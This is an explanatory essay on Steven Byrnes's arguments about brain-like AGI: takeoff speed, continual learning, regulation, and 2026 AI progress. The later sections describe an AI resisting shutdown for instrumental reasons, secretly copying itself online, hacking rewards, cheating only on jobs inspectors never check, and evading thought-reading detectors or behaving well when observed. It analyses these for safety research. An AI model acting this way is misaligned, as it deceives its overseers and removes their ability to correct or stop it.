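In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a small team could produce superintelligence with little hardware and almost no warning. "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff, or transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

He thinks the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple and that language models lack it. He expects someone to find this algorithm eventually. Training with it would then take roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation developers were using to train language models in 2022. Ten H100s could do that much computation in about three weeks.

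Byrnes also expects that once the new approach does anything impressive, very little work will remain to make it superhuman. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games, and it would look worse than existing AI until it could do that well. Once it could, he thinks its developers could quickly make it superhuman by adding artificial neurons, running it faster, or making copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

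Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. In calendar time, he expects the AI to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within zero to two years. At the fast end, a single training run could take it all the way in a week. The AI would not need to improve its own code for this to happen, though he thinks doing so could shorten the process further.

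Such a system might become dangerous before it reached the public. The team building it would have little need for revenue if computing were cheap, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by selling an early version. A group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could slow down and test, but Byrnes expects this to gain months at best.

### How much warning there might be

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects the first versions to be much less efficient. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, he suggests that an early system might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. He expects someone with a large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

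If early inefficiency multiplied the computing power needed by 1,000, a run of 10²² FLOP would rise to 10²⁵, the level of the EU threshold. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would rise to 10²⁷ and cost about $700 million at 2025 prices, which only a few companies could afford. Early inefficiency is therefore the main reason to hope that data-centre monitoring would detect the first brain-like AGI, although smaller groups could follow once the method improved.

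Greenblatt also questions how quickly AI passes through the human range. Between the 15th and 40th hours of a training run, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, went from about the level of the thousandth-best player to better than any human. Allowing for the best program size at each stage, he estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computation. If a human-level run cost $7,000, a 300-fold increase would cost about $2 million, which would hardly delay anyone. If it cost $700,000, the same increase would cost about $200 million, which a small team might need years to raise.

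Finding the algorithm could also take many large experiments. One commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain probably combines many innovations. Researchers might find a few of them and spend years with an expensive or mediocre AGI before finding the rest. Another commenter replied that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last piece. Byrnes accepts that the early work will be long and difficult, and claims only that little will remain after the first impressive result. Language models are some evidence against him, because they took years of research even though Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain their core ideas.

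Slow factories and laboratories would limit what a superintelligence could do more than how soon it could appear. Training would not need new factories if there were already enough chips, and Byrnes expects there to be enough to run hundreds of millions of AGIs. He thinks these could eventually replace human industry, starting with a few robots built from scrap. In his 2023 post he concedes that this would not work if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end graphics cards. A commenter on the later essay added that some science needs real-world experiments, however clever the scientist. Biology is an example, but an AI that wanted to release a dangerous virus might need only one laboratory and a few workers.

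Byrnes's scenario of a world caught unprepared looks less likely now that language-model agents do much of the programming at leading AI companies. In 2025 he expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines or programming tools. If agents can take on research as well as programming, they may contribute more to finding the brain's algorithm than he expected. The discovery might then come sooner, and from a large company that has many agents and is already known to regulators.

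Agents could help with defence too, for example by finding and fixing security flaws. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need, such as badly protected computers. Byrnes replies that a far more capable system would find opportunities the weaker ones had missed. This defence should help against a system slightly better than the defenders, but much less against one that is years ahead.

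### What regulators could still control

Byrnes's scenario assumes that training is cheap and that the remaining research will not take long. If training were expensive, regulators could watch the companies able to afford it. If it were cheap but the research took years, many groups would have weak versions, and governments would have time to learn from accidents involving them. Governance is hardest if both assumptions hold. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and organisations could then train a superintelligence, and that knowing what every large data centre was doing would help only a little. Monitoring electricity use would also help little, because hardware that drew 1,000 times as much power as a brain would use 20 kilowatts, at a cost of about $2 an hour.

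**Chip controls** could still slow a project down. According to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has proposed restricting chips made with a 28-nanometre process or finer, or hardware that can do at least 15,840 trillion FLOP per second. The second limit is about the speed of 16 H100s. At that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP would take a week, one of 10²⁴ would take two years, and one of 10²⁶ would take 200 years. The limit would therefore help if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, but would do almost nothing if the true figure is at the bottom of his range. A regulator would first see an unusual purchase, or several small ones that end up in one place. It would miss hardware that people already own, such as the roughly 130,000 RTX 4090s that Nvidia had sold by early 2023, apparently mostly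 to individuals.

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* also warns that an ethical AGI might need more hardware than an unethical one. A hardware limit set between those two amounts would then allow only the unethical one. If Byrnes's model is right, the difference may be small, because innate drives take up much less of the brain than learning does.

**Monitoring of use** means tracking what computers are doing. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and report any system that trained for weeks in simulated worlds and kept learning afterwards. On private hardware, there might be no visible sign until the AI began to act, such as an account that earned money by itself and used it to rent more chips. Banks and cloud companies might notice this before a regulator did. They could stop a clumsy system, but a superintelligence that knew about the checks would probably avoid them.

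**Liability** would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Byrnes thinks changes to liability law might help slightly, though he has no strong opinion. Under ordinary liability rules, a regulator would first learn of a dangerous system through an accident or a lawsuit, which is too late if the first serious accident is a takeover. A government could instead require developers to have insurance before they begin certain experiments. The regulator would then first learn of the system through an application describing it, and an insurer would have a financial reason to check it. Neither rule would do much to deter an anonymous group with no money.

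**Disclosure** rules could cover a system's design and abilities, however much computing power its training used. A developer might have to tell a regulator in confidence when a system that learns from reward and plans with a world model begins to master new subjects by itself. The regulator would first learn of the system from that report, or from an employee's complaint if the developer hid the result. The EU AI Act already provides a partial basis for such rules, because the Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. But the Act largely exempts research on unreleased models, and Byrnes expects the danger to appear at that stage.

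Byrnes doubts that governments could regulate researchers who publish papers about toy models. He cites American export restrictions on an algorithm, which failed to stop it spreading and which a court found unconstitutional. Requiring researchers to report results would be easier to defend than banning them from publishing ideas, but a regulator would have to keep the reports secret so that they did not help other groups build the same thing. A single report would also go out of date quickly, because a system that keeps learning may fail a test one week and learn to pass it the next. Inspectors would have to repeat their tests for as long as the system was running.

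## Whether it would arrive before AGI based on language models

If language models become AGI before anyone works out how the cortex learns, building a brain-like system and researching how to make one safe may both come too late to matter. Which comes first depends largely on whether language models lack some ability that more training and better tools will not give them. Byrnes thinks they lack one such ability, continual learning, which means continuing to acquire lasting knowledge and skill while in use.

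### Continual learning

Byrnes sets a high standard for continual learning in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). His examples are AlphaZero playing a million games against itself and a person spending twenty years in a new career. Both change permanently, build new knowledge on old, and discover things no one has shown them.

The numbers that make up a language model normally stay fixed in use, so it can take in new information only through its context window, the text it can see when it produces the next word. Some developers hope that longer windows or better note-taking will be enough. Byrnes replies that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has also developed new ways of thinking.

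Byrnes gives the example of a model trained on text that never mentions linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then given several textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. It produces each word by passing the text through a fixed series of layers, so it would have to work out matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors, all afresh in a single pass. One commenter described the limit in terms of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time. In one pass, a network can imitate at most about as many steps of gradient descent as it has layers. That might be about a hundred steps, whereas a program learning an Atari game may need a million.

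Another commenter objected that a model can write down a conclusion and read it on the next pass, so its reasoning can continue for far more steps than it has layers. Reinforcement learning might also teach it to write explanations that it can absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that if a model does not understand the subject, such notes are no different from more textbook text. But language models already solve long problems by writing out their reasoning, so the number of layers cannot be the whole obstacle. It is still disputed whether any text can give a model a concept far from everything in its training. The linear algebra experiment would help to settle this, but Byrnes says no one has done it.

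A few researchers have trained networks to imitate the process of learning. A commenter cited a network trained on recordings of another program getting better at a task, which then improved faster than that program had. Byrnes suspected that the network had simply picked up the winning strategy from later parts of the recordings. He suggested stopping the recordings before the original program had finished improving, to see whether the imitator would overtake it. The commenter conceded that the published graph did not show this, but was less ready to dismiss the network's results on unfamiliar tasks.

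Developers could instead change a model's numbers as it works. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI presented a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of adjustments to a language model. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning. He doubts that language models could keep teaching themselves new concepts in any such way, but in his essay he argues only that a model with fixed numbers cannot do it. That argument would not apply to a system that combined a language model with a good method of updating it.

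### The sealed box

Byrnes describes a test for open-ended discovery in comments on another of his essays, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see what they have invented. Humans have in effect passed this test, because they created science and industry with no outside teachers and with much the same brains as their ancestors had in 30,000 BC.

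Byrnes thinks present language models would fail. If their discoveries stayed in context windows, each model would have to learn centuries of unfamiliar science from its context window, like the model with the linear algebra textbooks. If the box updated the models' weights, something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. He expects errors to build up if the models keep whatever seems right to them.

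Suppose, for example, that each discovery depends on the one before, and the models judge each one correctly 99% of the time. The chance that a chain of 100 discoveries contains no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 discoveries, it is less than 1%. People catch many of their mistakes by testing ideas against the world, and the models would need some way to catch theirs.

In mathematics, a closed group of models could check its work with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A commenter thought that a new system using Lean made it more likely that such a group could go on learning. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before such programs existed. That is a real difference between the models and people, but it matters little when assessing what the models can do, since their developers can supply Lean. Lean's limits are a better reason for doubt. It can confirm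 that a proof is correct, but it cannot be used to judge whether a new definition is worth studying or to test a theory about cancer.

The test is also stricter than some practical questions require. Outside the test's box, language models can run experiments and consult people, and developers regularly train new versions. One commenter argued that a series of models already learns from experience this way, though the developers do much of the work. Another pointed out that AI research may not need many new concepts, because models have already learned the existing ones from text. If so, language models might automate most AI research and still fail Byrnes's test.

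### Forecasts and the record of 2026

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026), Byrnes wrote that he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years (2031 to 2051), but that it might take longer than 25 years or less than five. The range is a rough guess. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gave a similar figure of one or two decades for AGI of any kind. It rejected the idea that companies were simply slow to adopt AI, citing Byrnes's remark that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately.

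Byrnes used to predict that language models would plateau. In an early 2026 interview with Shapira, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he withdrew the word "plateau" because a system can keep improving at some things and never manage others, as chess programs do. He admitted he would probably have been surprised by how much language models could already do. He still expected them to struggle more the further a task was from anything in their training data.

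Notable mathematical results followed. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. In the summer OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that each solution cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI did not reveal how often it had spent that much without success. In September OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems that have each carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Willison notes that a dispute over credit followed with a mathematician who had been working on related problems.

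In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem in complexity theory and had been open since the late 1970s. Shortly before, AI results in mathematics were much more modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write and improve programs, on 67 problems. It made small improvements on 23 of them.

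These proofs show that language models can go well beyond what people have worked out. They are weaker evidence about continual learning, because a model with fixed weights can prove a new theorem using concepts it learned in training. In March, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. In August, Pixton (2026) wrote in *LLMs in math 2026* that the models had begun to improve his understanding of mathematics, but that the effect was still relatively small. Both wrote before the autumn's proofs. If mathematicians now build new theories on ideas that first appeared in those proofs, Byrnes's claim about concepts will be hard to defend.

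Progress on longer tasks bears more directly on which kind of AGI comes first. In the early 2026 interview, Shapira pointed out that, by the evaluation group METR's measurements, agents could already do tasks that take a person several hours, and perhaps fourteen. In a comment on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argued that even eight-hour programming tasks require no real learning. He imagined a person who had read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, and said this person could do the tasks by combining things they already knew.

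An agent that completes most short tasks can still often fail to finish a long project. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each task would finish the project about 3% of the time. With a 90% chance per task, it would finish 59% of the time. Agents might therefore seem far from working independently until quite late, and then improve quickly.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI may automate AI research but do not assume superintelligence will follow. They also expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, which would limit AI's effects on society more than it would limit research inside an AI company.

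In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At the 65% rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

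Byrnes (2026) kept his basic position after these events. In his annual review of 4 December, *My AGI safety research*, he repeated that the cortex runs a learning algorithm that is different from language models and more powerful. He may be right about the algorithm, but the events of 2026 make it more likely that language models will get to AGI first, or will do much of the research that leads to their successor.

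### Four orders of events

Language models could become AGI with something like their present design. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, an online post about the future of AI, considers both steady improvement and a sudden jump. In either case, the safety of language models would be the urgent problem, and Byrnes tells people who expect this outcome to work on it. Research on brain-like systems would still have some value, since an AGI might build one, but much of it could wait for AIs that would do it faster. The main exceptions are projects that take years however clever the researcher is, such as tracing circuits in living brains.

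Brain-like AGI could also come first, perhaps from a little-known laboratory. In comments on an online forum, Byrnes objected to an estimate that a new kind of AGI had less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years, though he would not have argued with "less than 20%". He thinks the right approach may already exist, because researchers have been developing alternatives to language models for decades and no one notices the ones that have not yet done anything impressive. Whoever succeeds will also be able to use the software that other companies have built for training large models.

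Safety work done now would matter most if brain-like AGI came first. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence would follow the first obvious signs within two years, there would be very little time to start a field of research. He described himself as arguably the only person trying to solve the alignment problem in LeCun's 2022 design. With so few people working on it, another researcher could make a large difference, and the work could be worthwhile even if the chance of brain-like AGI coming first were only 5%.

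If developers add lasting learning to language models, the distinction between brain-like AGI and AGI based on language models may stop mattering. *My research agenda and work*, a safety researcher's account of their plans, considers this hybrid the most likely route to an AI that could take control, but allows that Byrnes's version could overtake it. Byrnes argues that a model that learns indefinitely needs some objective to decide what to learn, and that this objective would gradually outweigh the good behaviour the model picked up from human text. A commenter thought developers could prevent this by continuing to train the model's character as it learned. Under either view, someone has to decide what the system's learning should reward, so research on reward functions would still be useful. Research on the brain's social circuits would help only if developers could translate it into rewards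 for a system that began as a language model.

Language models might also discover the brain's learning algorithm, or invent an equivalent, without being AGI themselves. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* includes a case where they automate research on their own kind of AI but never become AGI. Such models might also search for other kinds of AI. Brain-like AGI could then appear soon after research agents became good enough, and Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years would be a poor guide.

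Agents could also work on safety, but they would probably make slower progress. An agent can run a new learning algorithm and measure how well it learns, but no one has a test that shows whether a reward function will remain safe in a superintelligence. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about checkable tasks, agents may find the algorithm well before they find out how to control an AI that uses it. This is a reason to do safety research early and write it up in a form agents can use, with exact proposals, examples of how earlier ones failed, and any existing tests.

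### Signs to look for

Some observations would make one of these outcomes more likely than the others:

| Observation | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with fixed numbers run a company or a research programme for a year without help. | Language models become AGI first. | People are correcting mistakes that outsiders do not see. |
| A model that has spent months in a job does it much better than a new copy with the same notes. | A hybrid is close. | The notes are poor, or the model has only learned local facts. |
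| A small system learns from about as many words as a person hears by adulthood, then masters new subjects by itself. | Brain-like AGI comes first. | A language model wrote its training data, so it has benefited indirectly from far more text. |
| Research agents design a new kind of learning system that learns from much less data than they did. | Language models discover the brain's algorithm or an equivalent. | People supplied the main idea. |

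Comparing the model with a new copy is the most useful of these tests for judging continual learning. It separates what the model has written down from what it has learned to do, which is the distinction Byrnes draws between the 15-year-old and the expert. A company could run the test cheaply on any model it updates during use. The test should include some tasks the model did not encounter on the job, because a model that has only memorised the office's procedures would do no better than the new copy on those.

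A system that learned from as little data as humans do would be a more dramatic sign. Wilkins (2026) reported in August that babies still learn language far more efficiently than language models do (*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). But not having seen such a system is only weak evidence that none is close. AI companies sell their agents, so customers would notice if those agents began to learn on the job, whereas a small laboratory might not show outsiders its brain-like system even once it worked.

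## Writing the reward function, and why the default agent is ruthless

Whenever brain-like AGI arrives, its programmers will have to give it a reward function. Byrnes thinks that almost any reward function they now know how to write would make it ruthless, so that it would lie, steal or kill whenever this helped it get what it wanted. He made the case in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imagined conversation with an optimist. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

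### Byrnes's argument

1. An AI that can run companies for years or invent new sciences does things that random actions would almost never achieve. Something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about. Byrnes calls this kind of searching consequentialism.
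3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence has to search.
4. A search picks whatever actions score best. It avoids lying or killing only if something makes those actions score badly.
5. No one knows how to write a reward function that does this reliably.
6. A superintelligence will therefore be ruthless unless someone makes a theoretical advance first.

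The third step depends on the dispute over continual learning. The second step has the least support. When a commenter asked why there should be only two explanations, Byrnes replied that hand-written programs can also do impressive things, but that he doubts they could reach superintelligence. He added that if there were another promising approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. Another commenter noted that people learn a great deal just by being surprised, which seems to involve neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal.

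An obvious objection to the fourth step is that humans plan well enough to have built a civilisation, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave humans social instincts, and that programmers would have to work out how to give an AI something similar. He thinks this is probably possible, but he is not certain, because becoming kind may also require a human body and a childhood among other people.

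Byrnes has also said he would "definitely feel confused" if a company trained a language model by reinforcement learning alone, from random starting values, and it did not turn out ruthless, though he might not change his mind. The experiment would be useful on a weak system, but its result would be hard to interpret on a strong one, because a ruthless AI that knew people were watching would also behave well.

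### Why most long-term goals favour power and survival

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps the agent get something else it wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death.

Suppose an AI wants to design the best possible solar cell. The project will take ten years, and each year there is a 5% chance that the AI's programmers will shut it down. Its chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it can make itself impossible to shut down, the chance rises to nearly 100%. The calculation would be the same for any other ten-year project.

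Money and computing power are also useful for almost any goal. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes imagines an AI in a laboratory that secretly sends a copy of itself onto the internet. If the original wants to win video games, the copy can buy computing power for it. If the original wants to write an excellent scientific paper, the copy can run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters.

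The argument is much weaker for short or narrow goals. A robot with one minute to reach a charger gains little from a bank account. AlphaZero has no reason to seek money, because its world model contains only a board game. Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. A summary of his revised series, posted with *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, describes these instrumental goals as likely, but not inevitable, in capable agents that care about future outcomes.

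### Agents that exploited their scores

Researchers have many examples of agents that earned a high reward without doing what the programmers wanted. They call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

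In another experiment, DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

Language models do similar things. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems often write programs that contain the expected answers to the tests, train on data reserved for testing, and play down problems in their work. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly directed at doing well in training and evaluation. A correct reward function may not prevent such behaviour. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes how models can exploit flaws in the environment, such as an accidental clue to the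 right answer.

The agents controlling the boat and the robot arm found the loopholes by trial and error, without any model of what their programmers wanted. Their behavior is evidence that agents find mistakes in a reward function during training, but not that they learn to deceive. Byrnes's conclusion also requires an agent that understands that people would object and plans around their objections.

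### When cheating pays

Suppose an AI does office jobs and its programmers reward it for what they can see. Honest work earns 10 and cheating earns 15, because the result looks better. If someone catches the AI cheating, it loses 100. With a chance p of being caught, the average reward for cheating is

15 − 100p

This is more than 10 when p is below 5%. The programmers could raise the penalty to 1,000, but cheating would still have the higher expected reward when p is below 0.5%.

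| Chance of being caught | Average reward for cheating, penalty 100 | Average reward for cheating, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 | −185 |
| 5% | 10 | −35 |
| 1% | 14 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 14.5 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 14.9 | 14 |

Very large penalties also hurt honest agents. If inspectors wrongly accuse 1% of honest jobs, a penalty of 1,000 reduces the average reward for honest work from 10 to 0. The agent then has a strong reason to look innocent, whether or not it was honest.

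A more capable agent can cross the threshold even if the inspectors stay just as good. Suppose they would catch 20% of cheating on average. An agent that cannot tell one job from another should stay honest, because cheating would earn it −5 per job. A cleverer agent might notice that inspectors look closely at only 25 jobs in every 100, where they catch 80% of cheating, and never check the other 75. If it cheats only on those 75, it earns

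75 × 15 + 25 × 10 = 1,375

An honest agent earns 1,000. The inspectors never catch the clever agent, so it appears perfectly honest in their records. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the agent never incurs it.

Programmers could set traps by making some of an AI's jobs look unchecked. Byrnes recommends such traps for testing the AI, but he doesn't expect them to make it honest. He compares the AI to a prisoner whose guards have caught and punished him for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner will probably leave, because he learned from the punishments which escapes fail but never came to want to stay.

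Another objection is that training may favour the rule "don't cheat" because it is simpler than "don't cheat unless no one will notice". Byrnes points out that game-playing programs already learn exceptions when they affect reward. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost has turned blue. A preference for simplicity could decide between the two rules if they earned the same reward, but the AI will sometimes have cheated without being caught, so the rule with the exception will have earned more.

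### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. The name comes from a school of psychologists who studied behaviour and ignored thoughts. Almost every published reward function is behaviorist. He argues that all behaviorist reward functions will eventually produce scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something terrible.

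A programmer could instead add a detector that reads the agent's internal activity, and subtract 100 whenever the agent intends to cheat. Cheating only on unchecked jobs would no longer help the agent, because it would lose the points for the intention itself. Byrnes thinks human social drives work somewhat like this. For example, people can feel ashamed of a plan no one else will ever know about.

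The same calculation applies, with the detector in place of the inspectors. If the detector misses more than 95% of dishonest plans of a certain kind, those plans benefit the agent on average, and training may teach the agent to think in ways that the detector misses. Byrnes also thinks that some rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts make alignment harder. One example is curiosity, which depends on what the agent already knows because it rewards the agent for finding something new.

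### LeCun's intrinsic cost module

In LeCun's 2022 design, the intrinsic cost module does the job of innate drives. He suggests it might make low power and physical damage unpleasant and new experiences pleasant. It might also have social drives, so that the AI enjoys praise and people's company and dislikes seeing them in pain. He wants the module to stay fixed so that the system cannot drift towards bad behaviour.

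Byrnes objects that several of these drives would work against human control. An AI that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people refuse to recharge it. A curious AI has a reason to get away from people who give it nothing new to do. LeCun could remove these drives, but a system without curiosity might not learn much.

LeCun did not provide code for the social drives, so Byrnes guessed how they might work. In his version, people watch video from a robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 for things like praise, joy and pain. A network learns to predict these ratings, and the programmers freeze it and put it in the cost module. The robot could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also discover strange images that the frozen network scores as if they showed happy people.

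Byrnes concedes that an AI would not necessarily do these things. He isn't trying to get heroin himself, for example, although his brain would find it rewarding. But he sees nothing in the design that gives a strong reason to expect better. Freezing the network prevents harmful changes but also preserves its mistakes, and the AI can keep searching for them.

LeCun thinks of AI safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe, and has argued that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, because the robot takes control of its power supply only to avoid running out of power. The aircraft comparison is a better reply, since engineers could improve the cost module as they found faults. But an AI, unlike an aircraft, might behave differently when it is being inspected. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified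 form* suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might answer Byrnes's argument. It also recommends studying the architecture even if no one builds it, as practice for finding faults in alignment plans written by AIs.

### Silver and Sutton's adaptable rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, predicted in their 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from its own experience. They suggest basing rewards on measurements such as profit, exam results or heart rate. If a user asks for help with fitness, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into one reward, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user reports being.

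This would correct many ordinary mistakes. If the AI recommends so much running that the user's knees hurt, the user can complain, and steps will count for less. In a podcast, Silver extended the idea to an AI that makes too many paperclips. He said it would notice that people were distressed and change what it was trying to do. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

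In his 2025 reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that a capable AI could force the user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An AI rewarded for the user's results in a Spanish exam could threaten the examiner. Measuring satisfaction or distress doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could also force people to give good ratings or alter them so that they always seem happy. Byrnes argues that an AI that switches cleverly between 100 such measurements is no safer if every combination is dangerous.

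Whether his examples are realistic depends on how capable the AI is. A fitness program that can only send messages can't force anyone to run, so the user's complaints will work. Complaints stop working if the AI can control the person who makes them. This matters for Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, because it is aiming for superintelligence.

### Run, notice, patch

Reinforcement learning has produced impressive systems despite these problems, because programmers can usually fix bad behaviour once they see it. When the boat drove in circles, they could have added rewards for passing points along the course, or removed the reappearing targets, and then retrained it. Byrnes calls this process "the usual agent debugging loop".

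He expects the loop to fail once an AI can foresee the next patch and prepare for it. For example, the AI might copy itself to other computers before anyone notices.

There may be warning signs before this happens, such as an AI that tries to deceive people and does it badly. Byrnes expects programmers to train the AI until these signs disappear and then believe they have solved the problem. They could reduce this danger by never training the AI to pass certain tests, so that good results on those tests are better evidence that the problem is solved. But an AI that can recognise when it is being tested could still pass them.

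A commenter on the essay about Silver and Sutton was more hopeful, arguing that if developers have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable systems, they will have the tools for alignment by the time they need them. Byrnes replied that this is true only of obvious cheating. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model produced easily spotted lies, and he expected companies to train these away as they train away wrong answers in mathematics. But companies have little commercial reason to look for dishonesty that never shows up in the product.

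### Whether reward becomes the goal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent does not have to end up wanting reward. A reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. The robot in the corridor learns to turn left towards its charger, but nothing in this process makes it want the number 1 that its program records as its reward. Turner and Quintin Pope suggest that an agent, like a person, acquires many separate values, each active in situations like those where it formed.

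In the office jobs example, the AI might do thousands of jobs honestly before it is clever enough to notice which ones no one checks. By then it might have come to value honesty, and it would avoid cheating just as a person who has never tried heroin avoids the drug. It would therefore never receive the 15 points that would change its mind.

Byrnes agrees that learned values can override reward, and uses addictive drugs as an example himself. But he doesn't think this makes an AI safe. An AI that wants to write a good scientific paper, and cares nothing for its score, can still use stolen money to do it. He also thinks no supervision can ensure that an AI never benefits from breaking a rule. If the AI keeps learning, each time it benefits this way makes it a little less honest.

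Whether an agent learns to seek reward may depend on how varied its training is. *Physics of RL*, an early 2026 study, uses a mathematical model in which an agent can either learn behaviour that happens to earn reward or think about how to get reward. Thinking about reward helps in every maze, unlike a habit of turning left, which helps in only one. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at first. This is bad news for brain-like AGI, which would have to learn almost everything from experience. But the model is very simple, and researchers don't yet know whether large systems follow the same pattern.

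### Mixed motivations

An agent can also care about more than results. Most people want to get rich but won't rob a friend to do it, and they don't decide this by estimating the long-term effects of robbery. Byrnes accepts that an AI could have such mixed motivations, and his proposed remedy of human-like social drives depends on them.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of an AI's safety will come from something like virtues or rules against seizing power. These would not need to resemble human ones closely, as long as they produced safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually encounters. This is easier than building an AI that shares all human values.

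An AI may obey a rule and still defeat the rule's purpose. If it wants a bank loan and refuses to lie, it may mislead the bank by carefully choosing which true facts to share. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, and the essay acknowledges it. A rule against deception would cover this case better than a rule against false statements, but programmers would have to find a way to make the AI care about deception in general.

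Mixed motivations may also be unstable. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, thought the best argument for expecting pure goal-seeking was that, as an AI reflects on its motives, those concerned with results will displace the rest. A desire for a particular future gives the AI a reason to weaken any rule that stands in the way, and the rule may give it no reason to resist. But an AI that valued its own honesty could see such a change coming and refuse it. No one has yet built a system that could show which would happen.

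### Judging steps as well as results

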